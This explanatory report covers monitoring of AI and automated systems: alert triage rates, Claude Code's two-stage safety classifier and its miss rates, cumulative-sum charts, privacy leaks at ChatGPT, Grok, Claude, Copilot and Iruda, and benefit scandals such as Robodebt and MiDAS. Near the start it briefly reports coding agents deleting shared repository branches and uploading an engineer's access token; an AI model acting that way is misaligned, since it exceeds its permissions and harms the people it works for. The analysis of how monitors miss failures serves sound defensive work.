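Triage means sorting alerts so that staff first read those that are most serious or most likely to be real. An operator can also add a second, slower and more thorough check that runs only on outputs the first detector has flagged. This reduces false alerts, but either check can miss a real failure.

*SIR-Bench* (2026) tested an AI agent that investigates security alerts. The agent kept 97.1% of the real alerts and rejected 73.4% of the false ones. Its performance varied by type of attack, and for repeated password guessing it rejected only 61.0% of the false alerts.

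Anthropic uses two stages of checking in Claude Code, a programming agent that can run commands on a user's computer. Its internal incident log includes an agent that deleted branches of a shared code repository after misreading an instruction, and another that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. Automatic classifiers now take over approvals that users used to give by hand. The blog gu-log (2026) reported Anthropic's test results for them:

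| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, among 10,000 real ones | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed, among 52 real ones | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data thefts missed, among 1,000 synthetic ones | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed about 95% of the false alarms, but the share of real dangerous actions that got through rose by a factor of about 2.5, to 17%. With only 52 real examples, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

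Applying both sets of rates to the detector example, where ten outputs in a million are harmful, roughly shows the effect. The rates come from other tasks, so only the orders of magnitude are meaningful.

| Arrangement | Harmful outputs flagged, of 10 | Harmless outputs flagged | Daily review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 9 | 10,000 | 334 hours |
| With a second stage as accurate as the *SIR-Bench* agent | 8.7 | 2,660 | 89 hours |
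| With a second stage as accurate as Claude Code's | 8 | 470 | 16 hours |

In the last row, two people could read all the alerts, but the system would miss two harmful outputs a day, compared with one for the detector alone. An operator might accept this trade-off if the harmful outputs were rude replies, but not if they were leaked medical records.

The length of the queue is therefore a misleading measure by itself, since a system that dismisses every alert has no queue. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), which tested AI systems on 1,247 security alerts, likewise recommends reading the share of alerts sent to analysts together with the share of attacks missed. Its results also suggest that a second stage needs to retrieve records before it reaches a verdict. In the existing systems it studied, investigations that retrieved no records often dismissed real attacks.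 The paper's own system always retrieved some records before reaching a verdict on an attack. Its last stage correctly reversed 31 earlier verdicts, all on harmless alerts that would otherwise have gone to analysts, but the system still missed seven attacks.

After the automatic stages, a person usually has to decide. *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System*, by Lin and Zhang (2025), lists alert fatigue among the typical failures of monitoring. People who see many harmless alerts stop examining them closely. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the company's automatic classifier caught more dangerous commands than manual review did. According to the software writer Rick Hightower (2026), users approved 97% of permission requests and caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, while the classifier caught 89%.

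Anthropic sells the product, and a programmer who wants to finish a task is a poor stand-in for a security analyst. *SIR-Bench* estimates that experienced analysts recognise 85–90% of real alerts, but it bases this range on general experience, not on tests. Still, human review can be the weakest stage. If reviewers recognised only 13.6% of the eight harmful outputs in the last row of the table, they would find about one a day. A claim that monitoring would have caught a failure must therefore account for whether the people reading the alerts would have recognised it.

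### Cumulative-sum charts

Some failures don't show in any single output. If a welfare agency's program starts to refuse too many applications, each refusal may look ordinary, and the evidence is in a rate. One such measure is the reversal rate on appeal, counted week by week. It goes up and down by chance, so one high week proves little. A cumulative-sum chart adds up the excess from week to week:

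*S*_*t* = max(0, *S*_(*t*−1) + *x*_*t* − *k*), with an alarm when *S*_*t* > *h*

Here *x*_*t* is the rate in week *t*, *k* is a reference level above the normal rate, and *h* is the alarm limit. Each week the chart adds the amount by which the rate exceeds *k*, or subtracts the shortfall. The sum cannot go below zero, so a long run of good weeks cannot cancel out a later rise.

In this invented example, the reversal rate is normally 20% and jumps to 40% after a software change. The agency sets *k* at 30, halfway between the two levels, and *h* at 25.

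| Week | Reversal rate | Calculation | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 20% | 0 + 20 − 30, raised to zero | 0 |
| 1 | 40% | 0 + 40 − 30 | 10 |
| 2 | 40% | 10 + 40 − 30 | 20 |
| 3 | 40% | 20 + 40 − 30 | 30 (alarm) |

A lower *h* gives an earlier alarm but more false alarms. To calculate how many, suppose the agency decides 25 appeals a week, each with a 20% chance of success while the program works normally.

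| Alarm limit *h* | Alarm after the rise to 40% | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Week 1 | 21 weeks |
| 15 | Week 2 | Nearly 6 years |
| 25 | Week 3 | Over 70 years |

Each extra week of delay makes false alarms about 14 times rarer. An agency with only one chart might consider 70 years between false alarms too cautious. But if it has 200 local offices with a chart each, a limit of 25 gives a false alarm about every 20 weeks, while a limit of 5 gives more than nine a week. Real appeals are also less regular than this calculation assumes, because one court ruling can decide many similar cases at once.

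The chart is most useful for a moderate rise that lasts. If the rate rose to only 35%, *S* would grow by 5 a week and pass 25 in week 6, even though no single week would stand out. A rise to 28% would stay below *k*, so only chance fluctuations could set off the alarm. Reversals arrive late because an appeal can take months. They also reflect only the decisions that people challenge.

Someone who already knows when the rate rose can choose a limit that makes the chart look good. They could set *h* at 5 and claim that the chart would have caught the problem in week 1, but that claim is incomplete unless they also report that this limit gives a false alarm every 21 weeks.

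### Failures that no measurement registers

All of these methods need a check that can recognise the failure. Let *q* be the probability that a check recognises a failure when it examines one. The chance of finding at least one case then becomes 1 − (1 − *pq*)^*n*. If *q* is zero, that chance is zero however many outputs the operator checks. Li and colleagues' method also needs a way to label each output as a failure or not.

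*Evaluation Blindness* formally defines this situation as one in which a system is failing but every measurement in use has the values it would have if the system were healthy. It cites a system whose accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five measurement periods while the diversity of its outputs fell by a factor of 6.5. Anyone who tracked only accuracy would have missed the drop in diversity.

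The paper then distinguishes two kinds of blindness. Blindness is incidental if a suitable monitor, such as a search for personal data in a chatbot's replies, exists but nobody has installed it. It is structural if none of the available signals could reveal the failure. The paper's example of structural blindness is a bug in TRL, a software library for training language models. The library miscalculated a correction, yet the usual measures of training progress looked normal. A contributor found the error by comparing the code with a published specification.

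Whether monitoring would have caught a failure earlier depends on which signals count as available. The specification was public and anyone could have made the comparison earlier, but it wasn't among the measurements people take during training. Similarly, a welfare agency that checks sampled decisions only against a rule can't discover that the rule is unlawful, however many decisions it samples.

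Incidental blindness better supports the claim that a monitor would have caught a failure, but the operator can run a replay test only if it kept the right records. If the travel company had stored its chatbot's replies without the logged-in customer's account number, it could not have replayed the account-number check. It could only have inferred from how the failure happened that the check would have worked.

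## Where did privacy leaks in AI products begin?

In March 2023, ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. The fault was in the software that carried data to and from the language model, which was itself working normally. Other leaks began with a sharing button, an office assistant's permissions, and the private messages a company used to build a chatbot.

### Serving software: ChatGPT in March 2023

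OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* traces the fault to redis-py, an open-source library that connected the company's servers to a cache. The cache is a fast temporary store that saves the servers from looking up a user's details in the main database for every request. The servers reused a pool of open connections to the cache. Each connection had one queue for requests and another for answers, and the server matched them by their order.

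A cancelled request could break that order. In this example, the users are invented:

1. Anna opens her account page, and the server asks the cache for her details.
2. Something cancels Anna's request before the server has read the answer.
3. The connection goes back into the pool with Anna's details still waiting in it.
4. Ben opens his account page. The server sends his request over the same connection and reads the first answer waiting there, which is Anna's.

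Usually this produced an error, and Ben would have had to try again. But if Anna's data happened to be the type Ben's page expected, the server accepted it as valid and showed it to him.

At 1 a.m. Pacific time on Monday 20 March, OpenAI changed its server, which caused a spike in cancelled requests. Between then and 10 a.m., ChatGPT Plus subscribers who opened their subscription page could see another subscriber's name, email address, payment address, and credit card type, expiry date and last four digits. Some confirmation emails went to the wrong subscribers.

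OpenAI estimated that the fault might have exposed the payment details of 1.2% of the Plus subscribers who were active in those nine hours, but it did not say how many people that was. It believed that very few had their data shown to someone else, because that required another subscriber to open the page or one of the emails. It said a few cases might also have occurred before 20 March, though it had confirmed none.

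Users noticed the leak first and posted screenshots of unfamiliar chat titles on Reddit and Twitter. OpenAI then took ChatGPT offline. If the leak began with the server change, the exposure of chat titles went undetected for at most about nine hours. OpenAI discovered the exposure of payment details only in its investigation later that week, after the shutdown had stopped it.

The earliest signal was probably the spike in cancelled requests, or the server errors that came with it. An alarm on either could have woken an engineer. But it would have pointed to an unreliable service, and the engineer might have restarted some servers without suspecting a privacy breach.

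### Ownership checks and planted marker data

After the incident, OpenAI added a check that data from the cache belongs to the user who requested it. This kind of check compares account numbers, like the travel company's, but does so before a record is sent. If the record's account number differs from the logged-in user's, the system withholds the record, logs the mismatch and alerts staff.

The check prevents the disclosure and reports it. The way the failure worked strongly suggests that the check would have helped in March 2023, because it tests exactly the condition that failed. OpenAI also searched its logs for messages available to the wrong user and combined several data sources to identify the people affected. Its records therefore held much of what a replay test would need, though OpenAI has published no such test. It later improved its logging to recognise the fault if it happened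 again.

An ownership check misses cases where the system has stored a record under the wrong owner or logged a user in to someone else's account, because the two numbers still match. A comparison on the subscription page would not have stopped the misdirected emails, so each route by which data leaves the system needs its own check. Ownership checks also do not protect stored conversation logs from theft.

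An operator can check for leaks from the user's side by creating several test accounts and filling every field with invented marker text that appears nowhere else, such as a customer called Quillon Varr who lives in Ombrel Street. A program logs in to each account at short intervals, opens its pages and checks that they contain that account's markers and nobody else's details. Looking only for the other test accounts' markers would not be enough, because in a leak like ChatGPT's the stray data would nearly always belong to a real customer.

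This method needs no access to the inside of the system, so it can find faults in any component between the database and the screen. Its weakness is that it opens few pages. If one page load in 10,000 returns a stranger's data, the test accounts need about 30,000 loads for a 95% chance of seeing one. Ten accounts that each load a page every ten seconds make 3,600 loads an hour, so this would take more than eight hours, nearly the whole length of the ChatGPT leak. If real users load a million pages an hour, an ownership check on every load would find its first mismatch after about 36 seconds on average. Test accounts are therefore better at finding faults that affect many users or that a particular setting causes.

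### A product feature: shared chats in search engines

Most chatbots let users turn a conversation into a web page and share the link. Anyone with the link can open the page, and if a search engine lists it, strangers can find it too. Search engines have listed shared conversations from at least four companies, in most cases without any technical error.

In an early example from September 2023, Google's search engine listed shared conversations with Bard, the company's own chatbot. Willison (2023), a programmer who writes about AI, explained that the pages lacked the instruction that tells search engines not to list them, and thought the omission was accidental.

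At OpenAI, a privacy leak began with a design decision. Search Engine Journal, a trade publication, reported that the company had quietly introduced an option in 2025 to make shared ChatGPT conversations visible to search engines. The magazine *Fast Company* then found over 4,500 of them on Google, some with names, résumés and confidential work. OpenAI removed the option at the end of July. According to 404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google*, a researcher collected about twenty times as many conversations as *Fast Company* had first counted.

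These users had ticked a box labelled "Make this chat discoverable", with a line underneath about web searches. In *The ChatGPT sharing dialog demonstrates how difficult it is to design privacy*, Willison (2025) defends them against critics who found the wording clear. To understand the choice, a user had to know that a link can be impossible to guess and still open to anyone, that search engines keep an index, and that a website can influence what goes into it. Hardly anyone would want their chat on Google, so a sensible user might conclude that the box meant something else.

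Elon Musk used OpenAI's trouble to advertise Grok, the chatbot made by his company xAI. About three weeks later, *Forbes* reported that search engines had listed more than 370,000 Grok conversations. *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk’s Grok AI chatbot* (Nolan, 2025) describes medical questions, business details and at least one password among them. Grok's share button gave no warning that chats could become public, and two users whom *Forbes* contacted had not known that their chats were public.

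Shared chats from Anthropic's chatbot Claude also appeared in search results, on two occasions. *Claude's "Private" Chats Turned Up on Google* (Mukherjee, 2026) puts the number of chats listed in September 2025 at about 600. In late July 2026, Reddit users found that a search restricted to the web address of Claude's shared chats returned a long list. Some of the chats reportedly contained names, addresses and keys to cryptocurrency wallets (Nolan, 2026, *A trove of users’ seemingly private conversations with Anthropic’s Claude AI chatbot*). The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Think before you link* (2026), cites a count of more than 200 conversations and notes that the total number of affected users is unknown.

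### Why blocking search engines did not keep the chats out

WIRED found that Anthropic had blocked search engines' crawlers, the programs that read web pages for an index, from its shared chats since at least September 2025. It used a file called robots.txt, which lists the parts of a site that crawlers should not open. But a search engine can still list a blocked page's address if it finds the link elsewhere. Keeping the page out of the results takes a separate instruction, called noindex, which a crawler can read only if it is allowed to open the page.

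| Setting on the website | What the crawler does | Can the page appear in results? |
|---|---|---|
| Crawler block only | Does not open the page | Yes, if another page links to it |
| Noindex only | Opens the page and reads the instruction | No, if the search engine honours it |
| Both | Does not open the page, so never reads the instruction | Yes, if another page links to it |

Reports differed on whether Claude's exposed pages carried a noindex instruction. WIRED looked at a sample of the pages and found no noindex tag. On 27 July, Search Engine Journal's *Indexed Claude Chats Show Why Disallow Is Not Noindex* found a noindex instruction in the header that the server sends with each page, but the crawler block prevented Google from reading it. Search Engine Journal could not establish whether the header had been there before the weekend. Either setup would have let the chats into search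 results.

Anthropic maintained that the links could reach a search engine only after people had posted them somewhere public. This is plausible because, as the blog Pixel Envy explains, a search engine learns of an address from the site's owner or from another page that links to it, and Anthropic says it gave search engines no list of shared chats. However, Futurism (2026) reports that a user whom *Forbes* had traced in 2025 denied posting the link. This denial does not disprove Anthropic's account, because the person who received the link could have posted it.

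Anthropic could settle the question with planted data. It would create two shared test chats, each containing a different invented word, then email one link privately and post the other on a public forum. If a search later found only the word from the publicly posted chat, Anthropic's explanation would hold for links sent by private email. If it found the word from the emailed chat, links would be becoming searchable in some other way.

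### Why the same failure recurred

A share button that publishes a page produces no error, and the metrics a product team usually watches, such as how many people use a feature, would even have looked good.

The companies' safeguards also failed in different ways. Google forgot an instruction, OpenAI relied on a checkbox that many users misunderstood, xAI gave no warning, and Anthropic used a block that does not keep addresses out of a search index. A company that checked only for its competitor's mistake could have concluded that it was safe. In September 2025, Anthropic pointed out that it blocked crawlers and said that OpenAI and xAI had not.

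Neither Google nor Anthropic accepted responsibility for the result. Google said that websites decide which pages are public, and Anthropic said that its users decide what to share. Those users saw a notice that anyone with the link could view the chat, and many presumably took this to mean only the person they sent it to. Axios' *Users' Claude creations are showing up in Google search* (2026) describes the misunderstanding as treating a public link like a private handoff.

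Anthropic has a fair point that a public link is public, and a company cannot stop a recipient from posting one. But by 2026 it had good reason to expect users to misjudge this, since the press had covered the same misunderstanding at OpenAI, Meta, xAI and Anthropic itself within the previous fourteen months. Anthropic now says on its help page, *Public links for shared chats*, that every shared page carries a noindex instruction, and it advises users to treat a public link as public. Members of its Team and Enterprise plans cannot create such links.

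### What a routine search would have shown

The Reddit users found the Claude chats with one search query, which Anthropic could have run every day. This is unusually direct evidence that such a monitor can work, because outsiders ran the check on the live product and found the leak. It is still not a full replay test, since nobody has published when the first chats appeared in the results.

A useful routine has four steps, and the Claude case shows a reason for each.

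1. List every kind of public page that the product creates. Claude also publishes "artifacts", the documents and small apps that users make with it. Axios could still find these on Google on Monday 27 July, when the conversations had gone.
2. Search for each kind on several search engines. WIRED got about 612 results from Bing after Google had stopped showing any.
3. Open a shared test page as a crawler would and read the instructions it receives. This is how Search Engine Journal found the conflict between the two settings.
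4. Search for words planted in test chats, some with links that nobody has posted.

Search results alone do not prove a leak, because some people want others to find their chats, so staff have to open a sample to judge. The number of results can also mislead, as the first count of ChatGPT conversations did. A search finds a page only after a search engine has listed it, and cannot show who has already copied the page.

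Anthropic knew by September 2025, when it answered questions from *Forbes*, that search engines had listed shared chats. The Reddit posts came about ten months later. Most of the time lost after September 2025 was delay in responding, so a daily search might have changed little unless the company had also seen the problem differently. After the Reddit posts, the conversations disappeared from Google within about two days. The news about ChatGPT three weeks earlier gave xAI a reason to search, and a search could have found many of the Grok chats before *Forbes* did. OpenAI's detection delay could have been anything up to about seven months, because the reports say only that the option appeared earlier that year.

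Early detection matters because the operator cannot recall copies of chats that have become public. Digital Digging's *ChatGPT Confessions gone?* (2025) reported that OpenAI had removed nearly 50,000 conversations from Google's index, but 110,000 remained in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats* describes a similar collection from several chatbots. Switching off a Claude link disables the original page but does not remove any copies.

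### Permissions: Microsoft 365 Copilot in early 2026

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using a company's own emails and documents. A company can label an email "Confidential" and set a rule, called a data loss prevention policy, that stops Copilot from using anything with that label. In early 2026, this rule failed to stop Copilot Chat from using labeled emails in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. According to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), Microsoft blamed a "code issue", and other folders appeared unaffected.

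This was at least a near miss, though whether it was a privacy breach is debatable. Microsoft said that Copilot had drawn on emails that the users themselves had written, and that nobody had gained access to information they were not already authorised to see. But Copilot processed material that customers had told it not to process, and a user could have pasted a summary into another document without noticing that it came from a confidential email.

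Customers reported the fault on 21 January 2026, and Microsoft issued an advisory 13 days later, on 3 February. Computing's *Microsoft Copilot bug led to confidential emails being summarised* says the company began to deploy a fix in early February. The fault already existed when customers reported it, so it may have begun before 21 January, the start date some reports give. The detection delay is unknown because, as TechInformed pointed out, the public copies of Microsoft's notices did not disclose when the defect entered the software. They also did not disclose how many organisations it affected or how many emails Copilot processed.

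A permission test would have suited this fault. It uses planted marker data again, this time in places that the assistant should not be able to reach:

1. The tester puts an email labelled "Confidential" in every folder, each with a different invented code word.
2. Next to each one goes an unlabelled email with its own code word.
3. The tester asks the assistant about all the code words.
4. If the assistant knows a word from a labelled email, the rule has failed. If it does not know the words from the unlabelled emails, its search is broken, and the test proves nothing about the rule.

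The Office 365 for IT Pros article describes a small test of this kind, which began with a message labelled Confidential about something fictitious. A full test has to cover every combination of folder, label and assistant version, which comes to 36 for six folders, three labels and two versions. A test of the inbox alone would have missed the Copilot fault. Language models also vary their answers, so the tester should ask more than once. If a leak shows up in half of the answers, five attempts have a 97% chance of revealing it.

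No one has published a replay, so we can again only infer that this test would have worked. But by Microsoft's description, the fault depended on the folder, not on chance or a clever question. A test that included Sent Items would very probably have caught the defect on the first day it ran after the defect appeared.

Microsoft could have run it before each release. Its customers, who are also operators, could have run it too, but they don't know when Microsoft changes the software, so they would have to repeat it daily or weekly. Harry Mylonas, a cloud specialist quoted in The Stack's *28 days later Copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore*, argued that a customer's security is only as strong as the provider's latest code update. He said many executives believe they have met their duty of care once they have applied a label.

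Permission tests miss any route that nobody thought to include, such as a new type of folder or a document that quotes a confidential email without the email's label. They also cannot show whether the permissions are sensible. If a company has given all its staff access to the salary files, an assistant that reveals a salary to any of them passes the test.

### Training data: the Korean chatbot Iruda

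The South Korean company ScatterLab released Iruda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old woman, on 23 December 2020. The company suspended it about three weeks later, after complaints about its offensive remarks and its use of private messages. Users had noticed that some of its replies contained what looked like real people's names and addresses.

ScatterLab built its chatbot Iruda with messages from two of its earlier apps, Text At and Science of Love. People had uploaded their conversations from KakaoTalk, Korea's main messaging service, to have the apps analyse their relationships. South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission investigated and announced on 28 April 2021 that ScatterLab had used about 9.4 billion messages from some 600,000 people to develop and run Iruda, without removing or encrypting the names, phone numbers and addresses in the training data. The chatbot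 chose its replies from about 100 million stored sentences written by women in their twenties. ScatterLab said that it had filtered out real names automatically but that some had remained.

The matching practice is to scan outputs for personal data before they reach the user. A scanner usually combines several methods:

1. Fixed patterns find phone numbers, email addresses and bank details. For card numbers, a built-in check digit rules out about nine in ten random strings of digits.
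2. A language model trained to recognise names and places marks those that have no fixed form.
3. A comparison with the training data shows whether the reply repeats a stored message word for word.
4. The system blocks or masks what it has found and records the event, so that staff can see whether such replies are becoming more common.

Iruda's replies would have been easier to scan for personal data than those of most chatbots today. Iruda took its replies from a fixed store, so ScatterLab could have scanned every possible reply before release. When a model writes new text, the operator has to scan each reply as it appears. Even a good filter would have missed some personal data in a store of 100 million sentences. If one sentence in 1,000 contained personal data, and the filter caught 99% of those 100,000 sentences, 1,000 would remain for the chatbot to repeat to any number of users.

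The evidence for this monitor is inferred, and it is weaker than the evidence for the ownership check because ScatterLab had a filter and it failed. How much a better filter would have caught depends on the sentences, which outsiders cannot examine. Scanners have particular trouble with nicknames, names that are also ordinary words, and details that identify someone only to a person who knows them. For example, a former partner may recognise a message about a breakup even if it contains no names. Scanners also raise false alarms, for instance about politicians and shop addresses.

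The main violation was ScatterLab's use of messages from its two older apps for Iruda without consent. The apps' privacy policies had mentioned the development of new services, but the commission ruled that this did not amount to consent for Iruda. No output scanner could have found this violation, because using the messages would have been unlawful even if the chatbot had never repeated a name. The right check is to review, before training, what the people who supplied the data had agreed to, which ScatterLab's own documents showed from the start. The commission dated this use of the messages from February 2020. If the public complaints of January 2021 count as detection, the delay was about eleven months, although the chatbot had been on the market for less than three weeks.

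The commission also found that ScatterLab had posted 1,431 of the messages on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, where they stayed from October 2019 to January 2021. ScatterLab could have found them by routinely searching public sites for sentences from its own data. The commission imposed penalties totaling 103.3 million won, about $93,000 at the time.

### How common such origins are

Four cases are too few to show which kind of fault is most common. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) analyzes 202 privacy and ethical incidents from 2023 and 2024, taken from the AIAAIC repository, a public collection to which volunteers contribute. It sorts them into 13 types across four stages of an AI system's life. The incidents include confirmed harms as well as risks that had drawn public criticism or a government investigation.

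Many of the incidents resulted from organisational decisions and failures to comply with the law, as Iruda's did. A more accurate technical monitor would be of limited use in those cases, because the system is doing what its operator decided it should do. The study also found that AI developers, the organisations that adopt their systems and government bodies disclosed few incidents, and that few incidents led to legal action or corrective measures.

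The sample probably overstates the share of organisational causes, because operators rarely publish the technical faults that they fix themselves. The researchers acknowledge that incidents involving internal processes are absent or under-represented for this reason. They also grouped privacy and ethical incidents together, since the two often overlap, so their general findings do not give separate rates for privacy leaks. ChatGPT's cache fault might have been much less well documented if OpenAI had not disclosed its investigation. Users had seen the chat titles, but OpenAI found and announced the exposure of payment details.

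## Why did wrong automated decisions in public benefits continue for years?

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government demanded that welfare recipients repay debts it had calculated by an unlawful method. The software worked as designed, so monitoring would have found no technical fault. For years, officials in Michigan and the Netherlands also ran benefit systems that treated innocent people as fraudsters. All three governments had evidence of the failures long before they stopped them, whereas in a British case from 2025 the delay lasted weeks.

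### Robodebt: a year's pay spread over 26 fortnights

Australia's Department of Human Services developed a scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover overpaid benefits dating back to the 2010–11 financial year. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered a whole year. The department therefore divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, found that this "income averaging" was neither accurate nor lawful.

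An invented example shows how averaging creates a debt. Mia earns $26,000 in the first half of the year and then loses her job. She correctly reports no income for the second half and receives $500 a fortnight in benefits. Suppose a simplified rule reduces the benefit by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above $150.

| Per fortnight | First half of the year | Second half of the year |
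|---|---|---|
| Mia's real earnings | $2,000 | $0 |
| Benefit she received | $0 | $500 |
| Her earnings after averaging | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due on the averaged figure | None claimed | $75 |

Benefit due = 500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 150) = $75

False debt = 13 × (500 − 75) = $5,525

Mia owes nothing, but the program bills her for more than ten fortnights of benefit. Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount all year. People who claim benefits for part of a year rarely do, because they have usually lost work or have irregular hours. Anyone who worked through one such example before the launch could have seen the problem. Mia could disprove the debt with her payslips, but few people keep payslips for six years.

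Australia's robodebt program wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023), and several people took their own lives while the government was pursuing them for false debts. Some recipients could not answer the program's letters because of disability, distress or disadvantage, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

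### Why the tribunal's rulings did not stop Robodebt

The first warnings came before the scheme began. Legal advice in 2014 concluded that income averaging would not be lawful. In January and February 2015, the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, told the Department of Human Services that the plan might need a change in the law. LSJ, an Australian legal journal, reports that on 20 February the minister signed a document mentioning this. The proposal to the Cabinet did not disclose that the scheme would use averaging, and the royal commission found the proposal misleading.

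From 2016, recipients also began to win cases at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions. On 8 March 2017, tribunal member Terry Carney issued the first of five decisions explaining why the method was unlawful. In the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, a minister of a later government cites the commission's count of at least 424 tribunal cases on the use of averaging. The minister was criticising political opponents, but the commission's findings support the minister's main point.

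The department could have changed its policy or appealed, but it did neither. It applied each ruling only to the person whose case it was and continued to use averaging for everyone else. According to the Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, this worked because Carney's decisions came from the tribunal's first tier and were not public. An appeal to the second tier would have made the cases public, along with whatever the tribunal found about the scheme.

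The manager of the department's appeals branch told the commission that its 400 employees could not read all of the tribunal's 13,000 decisions a year. That is about 33 per employee. The branch had other work, but someone could have searched the decisions for the word "averaging" and read a few hundred.

The press and public were heavily criticising the scheme by the end of 2016, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA. The government did not announce until November 2019 that it would stop raising debts based on averaged income alone. That was 32 months after Carney's first decision and about five years after the legal advice.

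### MiDAS: fraud findings without an investigator

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013 to automate as many parts of deciding a claim as possible. MiDAS used logic trees, which are chains of simple rules, to find fraud. According to the federal appeals court ruling in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (Sixth Circuit, 2023), the program recorded fraud if a claimant did not return a questionnaire or gave certain answers to multiple-choice questions. The agency then demanded the benefits back, with penalties of up to four times the original amount.

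Several reviews later measured how often these findings were wrong.

| Fraud findings examined | Result |
|---|---|
| Findings that came before judges, in a state audit published in February 2016 | Judges upheld 8% |
| Some of the 53,633 cases that MiDAS flagged, in a state review reported in December 2016 | 93% wrong |
| 40,195 unappealed findings made by the program alone, in the agency's review of August 2017 | 85% reversed |
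| 22,589 unappealed findings that the program passed to an investigator, in the same review | 44% reversed |

The best-known reversal rate, 93%, comes from Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) and covers only part of the cases. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, 2017) reports the agency's later review of every unappealed fraud finding from October 2013 to August 2015. Across the two groups of cases in that review, about 70% of the findings were reversed.

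The error was usually the accusation of fraud. In most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not meant to deceive anyone. In others, the agency had relied on employers' quarterly wage reports and later discovered that the claimant had not earned those wages during the weeks of unemployment. Robodebt involved a similar mistake.

The findings that investigators had handled were wrong less often, but nearly half were still wrong, possibly because investigators started from cases that the program had already labelled as suspicious. The two groups of findings may also have differed from the start, so the gap between 85% and 44% does not reliably measure what human review adds.

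The agency disabled automatic fraud decisions on 28 August 2015, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020). By then, judges were rejecting its fraud findings, and the queue of appeals had peaked at more than 26,000 in April. In FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016), an advocate who accompanied claimants to hearings said that she and others had been telling the agency all along that its findings had no merit.

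The fund that received penalties and interest grew from about $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016. An official who judged the program by its revenue would have thought it a success.

Stopping the program did not correct its earlier decisions. The agency took another two years to finish its review and then began refunding more than $20.8 million. WKAR (2017) reported that the state had also dropped criminal charges against 186 people. About 3,000 claimants waited until January 2024 for a court to approve a $20 million settlement, which Carr (2024) describes in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*.

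### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax service, which pays parents an allowance towards childcare, wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud over many years and ordered them to repay thousands of euros. It also used a risk classification model to score applications by how likely they were to contain errors. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the model in a discussion of self-learning algorithms, which can change how they work without a programmer writing the changes.

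Nationality was one of the model's inputs. In July 2020, the Dutch Data Protection Authority ruled that the tax service's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and the tax service shut the model down that month. The tax service should have deleted its records of second nationalities in 2014, but in May 2018 it still held them for more than 1.4 million people, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020). The authority later fined the tax service €2.7 million, according to DutchNews.nl's *Tax office fined €2.7m for discriminating against dual national families* (2021).

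Low income mattered too. According to DutchReview's *Dutch tax authorities specifically targeted low-income individuals for fraud*, 82.3% of the 1,000 applications with the highest scores came from households with less than €20,000 a year. This should have prompted someone to check whether poorer households' applications really contained more errors. The figure alone does not prove bias, since these households receive larger allowances and may have more complicated circumstances.

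The model was only one part of the scandal. It selected applications, and an official then examined them and decided what to pay. Officials also kept secret lists of suspected fraudsters, some based only on unverified tips. Being on a list raised a family's risk score, so the score partly reflected suspicions that people had entered. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, people could not find out why they were on a list or defend themselves.

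The tax service's model helped select families for scrutiny, but officials demanded the repayments and the courts upheld them. A parliamentary inquiry found that the government had acted illegally and that members of parliament and the press had created hype about fraud, according to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). Without the model, some families would probably have escaped scrutiny, but those whom officials selected by hand would have faced the same demands.

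Complaints from outside government exposed the role of ethnic origin in these decisions. A childminding agency in Eindhoven noticed that a tax official was keeping records on parents with dual nationality. A daycare centre in Almere realised that half of its parents had lost their allowance and that almost all of those parents had foreign backgrounds. Both told the Data Protection Authority, which opened an investigation (DutchNews.nl, 2019). The tax service held the same information for the whole country and could have checked at any time whether parents from foreign backgrounds were losing their allowance more often than others.

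### Child Benefit in the UK: a failure noticed within weeks

In 2025, the UK's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), made a similar mistake but corrected it much faster. HMRC pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. To find claimants who had moved abroad, it sent claimants' details to the Home Office, which compared them with airline passenger data and sent back the details of those who seemed to have left the country for at least 12 weeks.

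The data recorded intended trips as well as real ones. A family that had cancelled a holiday in Portugal because of illness received a letter two years later, according to The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data*. Someone who flew out and came back by ferry also appeared to have emigrated.

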